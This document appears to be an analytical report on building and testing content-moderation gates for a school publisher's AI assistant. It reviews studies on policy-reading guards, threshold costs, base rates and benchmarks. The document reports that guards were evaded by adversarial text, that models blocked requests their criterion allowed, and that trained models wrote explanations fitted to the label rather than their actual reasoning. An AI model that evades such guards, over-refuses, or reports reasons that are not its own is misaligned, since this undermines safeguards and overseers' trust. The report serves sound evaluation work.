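The names of the answers can also change the verdict. Each answer in these tests had a short name and a description of when it applies. Rafe and Das kept the descriptions and swapped the names, so that "yes" stood beside the description for "no". A model that relied on the descriptions would still choose the same one. On the workflow questions, Jev chose a different description in 50.5% of cases, compared with 1.3% when it answered the same question again. On the question about future attacks, it switched in 97.2%. Gemma switched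 in 17.2% of the workflow cases, and four of the open decision models switched in 4.2% to 6.5%. With neutral names such as 0 and 1, Jev's answers barely changed. The publisher should therefore avoid a question in which "yes" means that a text is free of attacks, or give the answers neutral names and test both versions.

Guaranteeing an error rate leaves much more work for people. In the intent test, a threshold chosen on separate data let Jev decide 93% of requests automatically, and 4.9% of those decisions were wrong. That meets a 5% target, but the statistical upper bound was 6.6%, so the true rate could be above the target. To be 90% confident of staying at or below 5% on similar data, Rafe and Das tested 50 thresholds fixed in advance and took the lowest one that passed a strict test. Jev then decided only 52.8% of requests, so people would have to review about 470 of every 1,000 instead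 of 70. On the workflow questions, Jev could decide only 8.3% under the guarantee.

Even a well-chosen threshold can fail on requests the tree wasn't designed for. At the 5% target, Jev still assigned 31% of unrelated requests to one of the 150 intents. Adding an "out of scope" answer reduced this to 19.5%. This supports giving the publisher's purpose question a "cannot tell" answer, although several other models rarely chose "out of scope" when it was available.

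### Written instructions against past decisions

A publisher could give a policy-reading model the rules or show it earlier decisions. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, using 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky. Team members judged every post themselves. They then gave models either the written policy of about 3,000 words, or ten typical past decisions for each category and ten acceptable posts. The table gives F1 on a random sample of 1,000 posts and on 1,000 unmoderated posts that resembled ones Bluesky had acted on.

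| System | Random: policy | Random: examples | Similar: policy | Similar: examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 | .60 | .59 | .83 | .84 |
| Gemma 4 | .52 | .47 | .81 | .82 |
| GPT-5.6 | .41 | .42 | .79 | .76 |

Bluesky's own moderation system scored .22 on the random posts. Only 27 of those posts broke the rules, so small differences in score mean very little. The second group had about 346 violations and gives better evidence that the two methods score similarly. Bluesky's system scored zero on that group, but only because the team had chosen posts it had missed.

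Using examples was much slower or more expensive than using the written policy, because many examples included images that the model had to process again for every new post. Gemma ran about 6.5 times more slowly, and Gemini and GPT-5.6 cost about three times as much. Choosing the past cases most similar to each new post worked worse than choosing typical ones, because the similar cases led the models to flag too many posts as rude.

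The examples, which came from Bluesky's past decisions, also contained mistakes. The team reviewed a sample of posts that Bluesky had labelled and judged about 16% of them acceptable. Written instructions worked well only if they were detailed. Given only category names and short definitions, models flagged far more than people did. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. For the publisher, writing down when a quoted slur is acceptable is probably more useful than collecting old cases.

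Both methods work through the prompt, so this comparison doesn't show how well a classifier trained on Bluesky's labels would have performed. Majumdar and colleagues did test Llama Guard 4, which Meta had fine-tuned on a fixed list of harms. With Bluesky's policy in its prompt, it scored .24 on the random posts, while the general model it was based on scored .44.

### Familiar and unfamiliar policies

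A model can learn a policy during training or work out what the policy requires from its text each time. *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using a Korean model for company assistants. For each request, the model must choose one of seven actions, such as answering, asking for a missing fact, passing the case to a person or refusing. It can decide by producing a single token, or reason in writing first.

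The model's immediate decision was right 94.1% of the time on 2,800 cases of the kind it was trained on. The team found no benefit on these cases from having it reason and then write out a structured answer, which was right 93.5% of the time and took about 9 seconds instead of 85 milliseconds.

For unfamiliar policies, the team wrote a program that determined the correct action from a set of hidden facts, then had language models turn those facts into realistic cases, so no person or model had to label them. An earlier attempt to have two commercial models label real policy texts failed because the models agreed too little (kappa of .40 to .47).

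| 300 unfamiliar cases | Immediate decision | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Right action | 70.7% | 88.0% |
| Both cases right in pairs that differ by one condition | 36.7% | 80.0% |

The pairs are the harder test because the model has to detect the one fact that changes the answer. For the publisher, a pair would be two worksheets containing the same racist sentence, attributed to a speaker in only one of them.

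Han and colleagues then tested whether more training could replace the reasoning. They trained some models on contrasting pairs for three boundaries between actions, and others on the same amount of ordinary data. Without reasoning, accuracy rose by 17.5 and 20 percentage points on two of the three boundaries. The pairs didn't cover a fourth boundary, between refusing and passing a case to a person. Accuracy there rose by 4.4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. When the models could reason, the extra training no longer helped. Models trained on the pairs were right 86.9% of the time overall, compared with 88.7% for those trained on ordinary data.

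One compromise is to have the model reason only when its immediate answer is uncertain. This approach reached 85.7% with reasoning on half of the cases. The savings were limited because the model was often confident and wrong on unfamiliar policies. The cascades described earlier have the same weakness if they rely on a model's confidence to decide what to escalate.

These results come from one model and artificial policies, but they suggest that the publisher could use a fast trained check for a rule that has been stable for years and a reasoning model for a rule it introduced last week.

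### Models that skim the policy

A policy-reading model is attractive mainly because its verdict should depend on the written policy. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by taking content that broke a rule and deleting only that rule from the policy. The edited policy allowed the content, so the verdict should have changed to "safe".

| Model | Verdict changes to "safe" | Accuracy, original order of rules | Accuracy, rules reordered |
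|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 64% | 75.6% | 72.8% |
| Qwen3-4B with reasoning | 82% | 77.3% | 77.7% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 36% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

DynaGuard, a guard built to apply custom policies, had the highest accuracy with the original policy. But when the rules prohibiting a piece of content were removed, its verdict changed in only 36% of cases. Its accuracy also fell by 7.4 points when the same rules appeared in a different order. A buyer who compared only ordinary accuracy would have chosen the model whose verdicts depended least on the policy.

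*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes a similar failure in which models blocked requests that mentioned harmful procedures, even though the criterion they were given allowed such requests. The models' general caution outweighed their instructions, though blocking these requests may be sensible in other settings.

Li and colleagues propose a model that reasons about the user's intent and the relevant rules in a few internal states instead of in writing, then gives a short verdict that names the rule. No two training examples have the same list of rules, so memorizing a list or its order doesn't help. With ten of these internal states, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 84.5% accuracy and ran about 11 times faster than Qwen3-4B with written reasoning. Naming a rule makes a verdict easier to check, but a model could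 name a plausible rule that had no influence on the result. The publisher can run the deletion test itself by removing "religion" from its rule and checking whether the gate begins to pass attacks on religious groups.

### Transparency

Supporters of written rules argue that people affected by a gate should be able to read its standard. A teacher whose worksheet was blocked can find the word responsible in a word list, but she can't find the reason in a classifier's weights. The classifier's training labels may be thousands of separate decisions with no reasons given.

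A readable rule doesn't necessarily have predictable effects. In 2002, people choosing the strictest filter setting couldn't tell from its name that it would block a quarter of health sites. When a model reads a policy to reach a verdict, the policy's wording may also have little influence on that verdict. When Majumdar and colleagues asked models to cite the parts of Bluesky's policy that supported their decisions on 1,000 moderated posts, Gemma never cited half of the 177 rules, though some of those rules may not have applied to the posts.

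Written explanations don't reliably show how a model reached its label either. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta by rewarding correct final labels. The explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and the models increasingly produced reasons to fit the label instead of reasoning from the content. The explanations improved when the training also rewarded the quality of the reasoning.

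Transparency is a strong argument for exact rules but a weaker one for models that apply a written policy. If such a model blocks a teacher's worksheet, she can learn from the policy what the publisher wanted, but not why the model blocked it. A classifier with published results on tests like HateCheck may give her a better idea of what to expect.

### The cost of changing the policy

Dave Willner makes the best-known case for policy-reading models. He has worked on content moderation for nearly two decades and co-founded Zentropi, which sells a platform built on such a model, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) argues that trained classifiers always lag behind policy because every change requires new labels and retraining. With a policy-reading model, an operator edits a document instead.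 He reports that it took him about an hour to build a check for requests to undress real people in photographs.

Liu and colleagues' account of work at Meta also shows that labels are expensive. Policy staff first label a few hundred examples, then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who each produce a few hundred labels a week. Growing from a few hundred labels to a few thousand usually takes several months and costs at least ten times as much.

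However, results in the same paper also weaken the argument. Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers instead of having the model imitate examples, often did as well with a few hundred labels as ordinary fine-tuned models did with tens of thousands. The publisher might be able to collect a few hundred labels in a few weeks.

A policy-reading model doesn't remove the need for labels either. Willner's company trained its own model on contradictory versions of each policy so that the model would have to follow the text. *CoPE* (2025) describes five versions for each of seven subject areas, from very permissive to very strict, each with its own labelled data. The customer avoids that work but still needs labelled examples to check whether an edit to the policy had the intended effect. Willner acknowledges that he hadn't tried the undressing check on a second dataset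 and expected lower accuracy there. He also accepts that the approach suits categories people can reasonably agree on, and that a standard like "this feels creepy" may not work.

Editing text is clearly the faster way to make a change, but it saves less time than an hour's edit suggests, because the publisher still has to test the new version.

### Consistency

An exact rule always gives the same verdict on the same text, and learned classifiers can come close. When Han and colleagues restarted the same model on the same hardware, its decisions changed in 0.29% of cases when it answered immediately and 3% when it reasoned first. If a school ran 1,000 borderline worksheets through the reasoning version twice, about 30 might get different decisions.

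A word list that wrongly blocks a history lesson will block it every time, so consistency has limited value when the verdict is wrong. Some inconsistency also comes from the policy itself. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two people examined the cases on which two models disagreed and chose the better decision, but their agreement with each other was only fair, with a kappa of .27. Changing the technology will not make decisions on those cases consistent unless somebody first decides what the policy means.

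The publisher could save the verdict for each exact text and reuse it, so that the same text always gets the same verdict. This wouldn't make the check simpler, and two worksheets that differ only by a comma could still get different verdicts.

### New wording and other languages

The clearest advantage of learned checks is that they can catch wording nobody anticipated. *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives the example "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools", which demeans people without using an offensive word. A filter based on a list of slurs would miss it, but two of the three language models in the example flagged it.

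Putting rules in front of a language model can lose this advantage. *Where Does Rhetorical Distortion Live?* (2026) describes a system that looks for misleading rhetoric in influencers' posts. The model examines only the posts that hand-written rules and filters select, and 86% of posts trigger none of them. This leaves the model fewer posts to process, but misleading posts can't receive a label if the rules miss them, for example because their phrasing is new.

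Defenders of rules can reply that learned checks also have gaps, and that these are harder to find. Safety-Flag found that specialized guards raised fewer false alarms than general models but could miss more violations outside the categories their makers had documented. Anyone who reads a word list can see a gap in it, and the publisher can fix it the same day.

Language is one of the largest gaps. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of Llama Guard with GlobalLies, a collection of requests to write articles based on false claims. They translated the requests into eight languages. Ideally, a guard would flag all of them.

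| Language | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.2% | 6.1% | 42.6% |
| Urdu | 0.7% | 10.2% | 50.3% |
| Turkish | 0.2% | 7.6% | 33.8% |
| Igbo | 1.4% | 2.4% | 9.1% |

These classifiers date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't describe current products, but they still show how coverage depends on training. Khan and colleagues attribute most of the jump in the third version to a new category for defamation. Igbo, a Nigerian language with relatively little text online, gained far less than the other languages, probably because the training data contained so little of it. Many of the false claims also fit none of the guard's categories in any language.

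More recent models still vary widely. In one set of results from *SEAHateCheck* (2026), which adapts HateCheck to Southeast Asian languages, OpenAI's o3 caught 88% of implicit insults and a DeepSeek model caught 38%. A publisher that uses word lists needs a new one for each language, but it knows if it has no Igbo list. A learned classifier returns a score for an Igbo text even if it has learned no Igbo, so the publisher has to test it on labelled Igbo examples before trusting a low score.

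## Measuring a gate's errors and validating it

To test a gate, the publisher compares the gate's verdicts with reference labels, which are the judgements the publisher treats as correct. Reviewers can produce these labels by applying the policy exactly as written, or an expert, such as a teacher trained in child safeguarding, can use professional judgement. The publisher can also survey parents and use the majority's answer, or find out afterwards whether the content hurt anyone.

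### What counts as an error

Suppose a teacher asks for the news summary that quotes a racial slur, and the gate passes it for use in thirty classes. The judgements in this table are invented.

| Reference | Judgement of the summary | The gate's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Policy text | Allowed, because it quotes the slur to report news | Right pass |
| Safeguarding expert | Suitable at 15 but not at 10 | Depends on the class |
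| Majority of parents | The word should never appear in a worksheet | False negative |
| Actual harm | In one class, a pupil repeats the word to a classmate | False negative in one class of thirty |

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026) measures how far agreement with human moderators diverges from consistency with the written rules on Reddit, where both authors work. On a random sample of about 26,900 decisions to remove or approve posts, a model's F1 against the moderators' decisions was only 45.7%. A second language model then received each post, the written rules and the first model's decision, and judged whether the decision followed from the rules. It did in 92.3% of cases, counting decisions that an ambiguous rule could reasonably support. When the first model approved a post that moderators had removed, the rules could support the approval about 80% of the time.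 About 6% of the decisions that matched the moderators' had no support in the rules.

The 92.3% figure is a lenient measure of the model's performance, because an approval is defensible whenever no rule prohibits the post, and a vague rule can make both verdicts defensible. The auditor was also a language model. Its assessments had a correlation of .66 with those of 121 people, but the comparison covered only 30 cases.

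In a second experiment, O'Herlihy and Català had the auditor check 37,286 decisions from one community three times, giving it more of the rules' text each time. With only the rules' titles, 18.2% of decisions were ambiguous, meaning that the rules could also have supported the opposite verdict. Short descriptions reduced this to 8.8%, and the full text with examples and exceptions reduced it to 7.4%. For removals, the descriptions alone reduced the share from 32.0% to 10.2%. A publisher can therefore remove some disagreement about what counts as an error by writing its rules in more detail.

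Models can disagree about how to label the same post. Majumdar and colleagues describe a post that one model labelled intolerant because it targeted Christian sentiments, and another labelled rude because of its crude language. Under the publisher's rule, the post could count as an attack on people for their religion on the first reading, but would be allowed on the second.

The policy text is probably the best main reference for the publisher, because the gate's job is to enforce that text. *CoPE* adds the practical reason that large platforms write the policies for their frontline reviewers as black-and-white codes, so that different people reach the same verdict, and reserve discretion for small teams that handle very few cases. But a gate can match a bad policy perfectly. If the policy allows slurs in news summaries and pupils keep repeating them, the publisher needs to change the policy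 even though the gate made no error. The publisher should therefore record complaints and incidents separately from the gate's errors.

To label their image benchmark, Lu and colleagues had two language models judge every case twice. Experts decided any case on which the four judgements differed, and checked 300 of the unanimous ones in case the models had made the same mistake. The team removed cases that were still ambiguous after expert review. Removing them makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real traffic, so a publisher that does the same should report how many cases it removed.

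### Why most stops can be wrong

Suppose the publisher's assistant receives a million requests, of which 1 in 1,000 violates the rule. The gate catches 95% of the 1,000 violations, which is 950. If it also wrongly stops 1% of the 999,000 acceptable requests, it makes 9,990 wrong stops, so only 8.7% of its stops are right. In general:

share of stops that are right = b × c / [b × c + (1 − b) × w]

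Here b is the base rate, c is the share of violations caught, and w is the false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Right stops | Wrong stops | Share of stops that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 950 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.05% | 950 | about 500 | 66% |

Catching more violations would barely raise the share of stops that are correct. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a gate that caught every violation would still be right in only 9.1% of its stops. The 5% row is realistic for some current guards. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its models stopped 3.69% to 5.05% of acceptable text requests in real traffic, and 0.11% to 0.60% of acceptable requests in traffic that included images.

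Test sets hide this problem because about half of their items are usually violations. On such a set, 99% of the items that the gate with a 1% false-positive rate stopped would be violations. The publisher should therefore recalculate the share of correct stops using the two error rates from the test and its own base rate.

Mistakes in the reference labels also matter more when violations are rare. Suppose reviewers label 100,000 random requests, recognize all 100 real violations, and wrongly mark 0.5% of the acceptable requests as violations, which adds about 500 false labels. If the gate stops 95 of the real violations and about 5 of the mislabelled requests, it appears to catch 100 of 600 violations, or 17%, when it actually catches 95%. Before concluding that a gate misses a lot, the publisher should have a second person check the supposed misses.

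### Letting costs set the threshold

A gate that returns a score needs a threshold, and the right one depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let M be the cost of a miss and W the cost of a wrong stop. If an item has probability p of being a violation, passing it costs p × M on average and stopping it costs (1 − p) × W. Stopping is cheaper when:

p > W / (W + M)

If the publisher thinks that one racist joke on a pupil's screen is as bad as 50 wrongly blocked worksheets, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The publisher might choose a higher threshold for teachers, who can review a worksheet before a class sees it.

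A gate can also send an item to a person for review, which has its own loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a wrong stop, 50 for a miss and 0.2 for a review, and the reviewer is always right. If p is the probability that an item violates the criterion, the gate should pass the item when 50p is below 0.2, which means p is below 0.4%. It should stop the item when 1 − p is below 0.2, which means p is above 80%. Everything in between goes to the reviewer. If that is more than the reviewer can read, the publisher has to assign a higher loss to each review, which narrows the range.

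These formulas work only if a score of 2% means that about 2 in 100 items with that score are violations. If the scores aren't calibrated, the publisher can try different thresholds on labelled examples and calculate the total cost of the errors for each, but it has to weight the examples to match its base rate.

*AgentPolicyForge* (2026) shows how much the weighting matters. Its guard grades the actions of AI agents by how serious a response they need. In one setting the system blocked only actions at level 4, and in the other it blocked everything from level 2 up. The team rescored saved results, so the guard's predictions were identical in both settings.

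| Block rule | Attacks missed | Harmless episodes blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Level 4 only | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Level 2 and above | 3.2% | 14.6% |

The strict rule lowers the miss rate by 16.4 percentage points and raises the rate of wrong blocks by 11 points. If half of all episodes were attacks, it would be the better choice as long as a miss was at least 0.67 times as bad as a wrong block. If only 1 in 1,000 were an attack, a miss would have to be about 670 times as bad. The threshold can also change which guard looks better. After further training, one version missed fewer attacks than another under the lenient rule (8.2% compared with 10.8%) but slightly more under the strict one.

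### Testing each question alone

If the gate wrongly stops a worksheet, the verdict alone doesn't show which answer was wrong, so the publisher should first test each question separately, on the kind of content that would reach it in the tree. The purpose question only receives texts that quote an attack, so a test full of fractions worksheets would make it look much more accurate than it is. The purpose question may well be the weakest. In Lu and colleagues' benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 had a macro-F1 of 82.8 on rules about content, such as whether an injury is visible, but 67.4 on rules about justifications, such as education or news.

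Each question also needs testing in more than one form. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. They kept the definitions the same but varied whether the model gave the two labels together or separately, in which order it gave them, whether it received one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. This produced 12 designs, any of which a researcher might reasonably have chosen.

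When a model repeated the same design, its labels agreed with a median kappa of .91. The median was .76 between designs and .54 between the models and the majority of human raters. Depending on the model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. Much of this variation came from the choice of model, since GPT-5.4 averaged 18.6% and the older GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. The effect of the design was hard to predict. Giving the models six tweets at once raised the share labelled as hate speech for three of them and lowered it for four.

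The publisher can look for doubtful answers by running at least two reasonable designs on the same worksheets and examining the worksheets whose answers change. The designs should also vary the wording of the question. Reiter and colleagues kept the wording constant, but Rafe and Das's test with swapped answer names showed that wording can change half of a model's decisions. Asking the model how confident it is would be less useful. That request changed the labels, raising the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points and lowering the share labeled hate speech by 1 point. The stated confidence also matched the models' own repeated answers better than it matched people's labels.

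Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used Rasch measurement, a method from educational testing, to separate a demanding question from a strict rater. For one comment, question and rater, the model is:

log(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

On the left, p_k is the probability that the rater chooses a given answer, such as "strongly agree", and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next milder one. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, δ is how much hatefulness the question requires, α is how reluctant the rater is to call a comment hateful, and τ_k is the extra amount needed to move from the milder answer to the given one. More than 11,000 people had already rated 50,070 comments on ten questions, and their ratings fixed the scale. Sachdeva and Boudol then placed nine language models on it.

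All nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person. They were especially likely to label a comment as hate speech overall, but generally less likely than expected to label it as dehumanizing or as a call for violence or genocide. The publisher could therefore expect many false alarms from a catch-all question such as "does this demean people in some way not covered above?" and more misses from narrow questions.

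The four weakest models were less likely to choose the more hateful answers when the list of questions began with genocide instead of ending with it, with odds ratios of 1.31 to 1.84. At 1.84, a model that would have chosen the more hateful of two neighbouring answers 50% of the time would choose it 35% of the time. The changes for the other five models weren't statistically significant. Asking the questions one at a time gave broadly the same strictness as asking them together in the original order, so separate calls are a sensible precaution for a publisher that uses a small model.

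Errors can also differ depending on which group the content attacks. On a larger set of 5,990 comments, all nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than expected from their general strictness, and most flagged comments about gay people less readily. An average over all groups would hide these differences, so the publisher should calculate its error rates separately for each religion and origin that appears often in its materials.

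### Testing the rule that combines the answers

A tree with four yes-or-no questions has 16 possible combinations of answers, and the publisher should check that each leads to the intended verdict. This takes about ten minutes, but it doesn't show whether the tree's verdicts match people's judgement of the same content.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested this with four invented codes, for clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each code banned three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. One group reported which of these features an item had, without knowing the rule, and a program counted a violation if they reported any. Another group read the rule and judged directly whether the item broke it. For each code, 20 people in each group judged each of 2,000 items.

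The program found more violations than the direct judges under all four codes. The gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and dogs. The two groups' verdicts differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals. Telling the first group the setting, such as an office or school for the clothes, did not close the gap. Models trained on the first group's answers also found too many violations.

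Balagopalan and colleagues conclude that people judge rule violations as a whole, and that no one can neatly split this judgement into facts and a rule. In Zufall and colleagues' trial, separate questions brought laypeople closer to the prosecutors' verdicts. Both findings can hold, despite the apparent conflict, because Balagopalan and colleagues compared the combined answers with ordinary people's direct judgements, while Zufall and colleagues compared them with trained lawyers' judgements. A tree can move laypeople's answers away from the judgements they would make directly and closer to those of lawyers.

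The direction of the gap may also depend on the rule. Under the invented codes, any single "yes" made a violation, so people who said "yes" too readily always produced too many violations. In the publisher's tree, a hasty "yes" to the target or attack question makes a stop more likely, but a hasty "yes" to the quotation or purpose question makes a pass more likely. The publisher can't tell in advance which effect will be larger, but it could have some reviewers answer the four questions for 200 worksheets and others apply the written rule directly to the same ones. If the tree stops far more of them, the questions may be too broad, or the reviewers applying the rule may be making allowances that it doesn't contain. The publisher then has to decide which set of decisions it wants.

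### Testing the whole gate

The next test sends complete requests through the assistant and the gate together. It needs acceptable requests as well as violating ones, as *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) illustrates. Two text-only guards blocked none of 100 harmful requests sent as images, and none of the harmless ones, because the images never reached them. Both worked normally on ordinary text, so the zero result doesn't show poor judgement. A third guard, which could read images, blocked 99 of 100 harmful requests. It blocked them 85 to 88 percentage points more often than ordinary harmless requests, but only 18 to 23 points more often than difficult harmless ones.

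The test also has to distinguish the gate's blocks from the model's own refusals. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), a classifier blocked 17.4% of a set of harmless but alarming prompts to Claude Opus 5, and the model itself refused another 6.2%. Retraining the model would have fixed only about a quarter of these failures. Searching for typical refusal phrases can also miscount refusals. A program that did this found refusals in 32.8% of GPT-5 mini's replies, while judges who considered the whole reply found them in 20.9%, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. The program undercounted Opus 5's refusals, finding 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%, because Opus 5 worded them conversationally.

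### Matched pairs and policy-specific tests

The best-known test for false alarms is *XSTest* (2023). It has 250 safe prompts of ten types, many of which use alarming words in a harmless sense, as when a pupil wants to avoid "bombing" a test. It also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. A gate that reacts only to words will treat a safe prompt and its unsafe version alike. The unsafe prompts are meant to catch models that comply with everything, but according to the paper, they aren't a full test of safety.

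*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 4.0% and a false-negative rate of 4.5% for its guard. The slower model used to train it had rates of 4.8% and 3.0%. The new guard wrongly flagged 10 safe prompts, compared with 12 for the slower model, and missed 9 unsafe prompts, compared with 6. These differences are too small to show which guard is better.

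*XSTest* has also become so easy that it no longer separates good systems from bad ones. In the *Door-in-the-Face* tests, current leading models refused 0.4% to 2.8% of *XSTest* prompts, but 15.2% to 45.2% of the harmless prompts in a newer set, FalseReject. In *Exstill* (2026), a vendor's comparison of its own two guards with four public ones, all six scored between 89 and 95 on *XSTest*, yet they flagged from 7.2% to 90.5% of the thousand hardest harmless prompts in another set, OR-Bench.

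A guard can flag too much on one test set and miss too much on another. On *TRACE* (2026), which tests 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers, Google's ShieldGemma models had a much higher false positive rate than false negative rate. On another benchmark, described below, the smaller ShieldGemma missed 97% of the violations in one category of social media content. Islam and colleagues' guard wrongly flagged 6% of acceptable prompts in the test that came with its training data and 40% in a different one. Some of this variation probably comes from the tests' different definitions of "unsafe", so these figures partly measure how far each test's policy is from the guard's.

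A publisher therefore needs a test built from its own policy. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) show how to build one on a large scale in *POLY-GUARD*. They collected more than 150 policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies, and extracted over 1,000 rules in eight fields, including education. For each rule, they had a language model with few safeguards write examples that violate it, then used a second prompt to turn each one into an acceptable example on the same topic. The test set contains over 100,000 items.

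The results for 19 guards varied widely. In education, where the rules cover matters such as cheating and pupils' privacy as well as biased content, IBM's Granite Guardian 3B found 84% of violations, Llama Guard 4 found 23% and Microsoft's Azure Content Safety found under 2%. Azure's product is a filter for hate and violence, so it can miss plagiarism and still be useful for its purpose. But a school can't assume that a general filter enforces the school's rules.

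On social media rules, the guards averaged 70% precision and 48% recall, which Kang and colleagues describe as a bias towards avoiding false positives. But half of the items are violations, so these averages imply that the guards wrongly flagged roughly 20% of the acceptable ones. If only one item in 1,000 were a violation, the same error rates would make only about 0.2% of flags correct. That share would be higher on real traffic, because most acceptable posts are much easier to classify than the ones in this set.

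The publisher could apply the method to its own rule with a few hundred pairs of texts. For example, one text might criticize a religion's teaching while its twin insults the religion's followers. The gate should get credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. People should check the labels, since a language model may not have written what its instructions asked for.

### Choosing a threshold on separate data

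Suppose the publisher tries 50 thresholds on 500 labelled worksheets and keeps the one with the fewest errors. Some of that low error count is luck, because the threshold suits those particular worksheets. The publisher should instead divide its labelled data into three parts: one to write and adjust the questions, one to choose the threshold, and one, which nobody examines until the end, to measure the error rates. Worksheets based on the same source text belong in the same part, or the final test will contain near-copies of items the publisher has already used. If the publisher changes the gate after seeing the final results, it needs new data for the next final test.

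The measured error rate is still only an estimate. Formally guaranteeing that the true rate stays below a limit can add a lot of human review. In Rafe and Das's intent test, the guarantee left people with almost seven times as many requests to review.

### How many examples are enough

A gate that misses nothing in 300 tests may still have a miss rate of about 1%, because a gate with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through 300 tests without a miss. As a rule of thumb, if n tests produce no errors, the publisher can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. To rule out a miss rate above 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 violating examples without a miss. If 1 in 1,000 requests is a violation, a random sample would need about three million requests to include that many, so test sets for misses nearly always consist of examples that somebody wrote or selected. The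 measured miss rate applies only to those examples, which may be easier or harder than what pupils type.

Very low false-positive rates are just as hard to confirm. At a rate of 0.05%, the gate would be expected to flag only 2.5 of 5,000 acceptable conversations. If the publisher finds two flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.005% to 0.14%. In the example with a million requests, between 40% and 95% of stops would then be right, a range too wide for planning the reviewer's workload.

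*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) acknowledges that one of its false-positive rates comes from only 26 acceptable examples, although that part of the test contains 999 items. With 26 examples, one more mistake raises the rate by almost four percentage points, and even zero errors would be consistent with a true rate of up to 11%. The paper also ran each guard only once and gives no margins of error, although some of its rankings depend on differences of a few thousandths.

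All of this assumes that the examples are independent. If the publisher's 300 tests are all rewordings of the same joke about immigrants, the publisher learns how the gate handles that joke but little about how it handles other content.

### Finding misses after release

Once the gate is live, the publisher's reviewers will mostly see what it stops. In the example with a 1% false-positive rate, they could examine all 10,940 stops and find that 950 were correct, but they would learn nothing about the 50 violations among the 989,060 requests that the gate passed. If pupils then discovered a coded insult that the gate doesn't recognize and used it 500 times, the reviewers' figures would not change. Training on the reviewed items would not solve this, because they contain no examples of what the gate misses.

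The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of passed traffic. Of the common methods, only this one can estimate the overall miss rate without assuming where the misses are. But with 50 misses in 989,060 items, a reviewer who reads 100 a day would find one about every 200 days. The publisher can find misses faster by sampling more heavily from items that scored just below the threshold. If 20,000 passed items are in that range and the reviewer finds two violations in a sample of 1,000, that suggests about 40 misses in the range. If another 1,000 from the remaining 969,060 items contain no violations, the rule of thumb still allows a miss rate of up to 0.3%, or about 2,900 misses. Sampling near the threshold is an efficient way to find borderline misses, but it reveals little about violations that scored well below the threshold, such as the coded insult.

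In a shadow deployment, the gate runs on real traffic and records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. This is the best way to learn before launch how many requests the gate would stop and whose they are. It also lets the publisher check whether a request flagged by a pre-generation check would have led to a violation, because the model still produces the output that a live gate would have prevented. A school can't let racist content through for the sake of measurement, so the new gate should run in shadow while the old one continues to act. The output will still be missing for requests that the old gate blocks.

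A shadow gate doesn't supply reference labels, so somebody still has to review its verdicts. It also can't show how people will react to being blocked, because it doesn't block anything. If pupils rephrase blocked requests, the flag rate may change.

Running two gates gives a rough estimate of how many violations both miss, using a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose the live gate catches 950 real violations, the shadow gate catches 900, and 860 of these are caught by both. If the gates miss violations independently, the estimated total is 950 × 900 / 860, or about 994. At least one gate caught 990, so both missed about four. But if neither gate recognizes the coded insult, the estimate leaves out all 500 of its uses.

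Appeals help identify wrong stops and take little effort to collect, but they come only from people who know they can appeal and think it worth the trouble. A history teacher with a blocked lesson may complain, while a ten-year-old will probably just ask for something else. So if the publisher upholds 60% of appeals, it can't conclude that 60% of all stops were wrong. Appeals hardly ever reveal misses, because a pupil who asks for a racist joke and gets one has no reason to appeal. A button for reporting content would catch some misses, but only those that reach somebody who objects.

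Adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to get past the gate, can find misses that no sample would contain. Kang and colleagues took violating items that five guards had all caught and added text designed to confuse the guards. WildGuard then missed 20% of them, and Granite Guardian 5B missed 93%. Such a test shows that a weakness exists but not how often anyone exploits it, since the result depends on the testers' skill and persistence. It also finds only attacks somebody thought to try, and it usually doesn't measure false positives.

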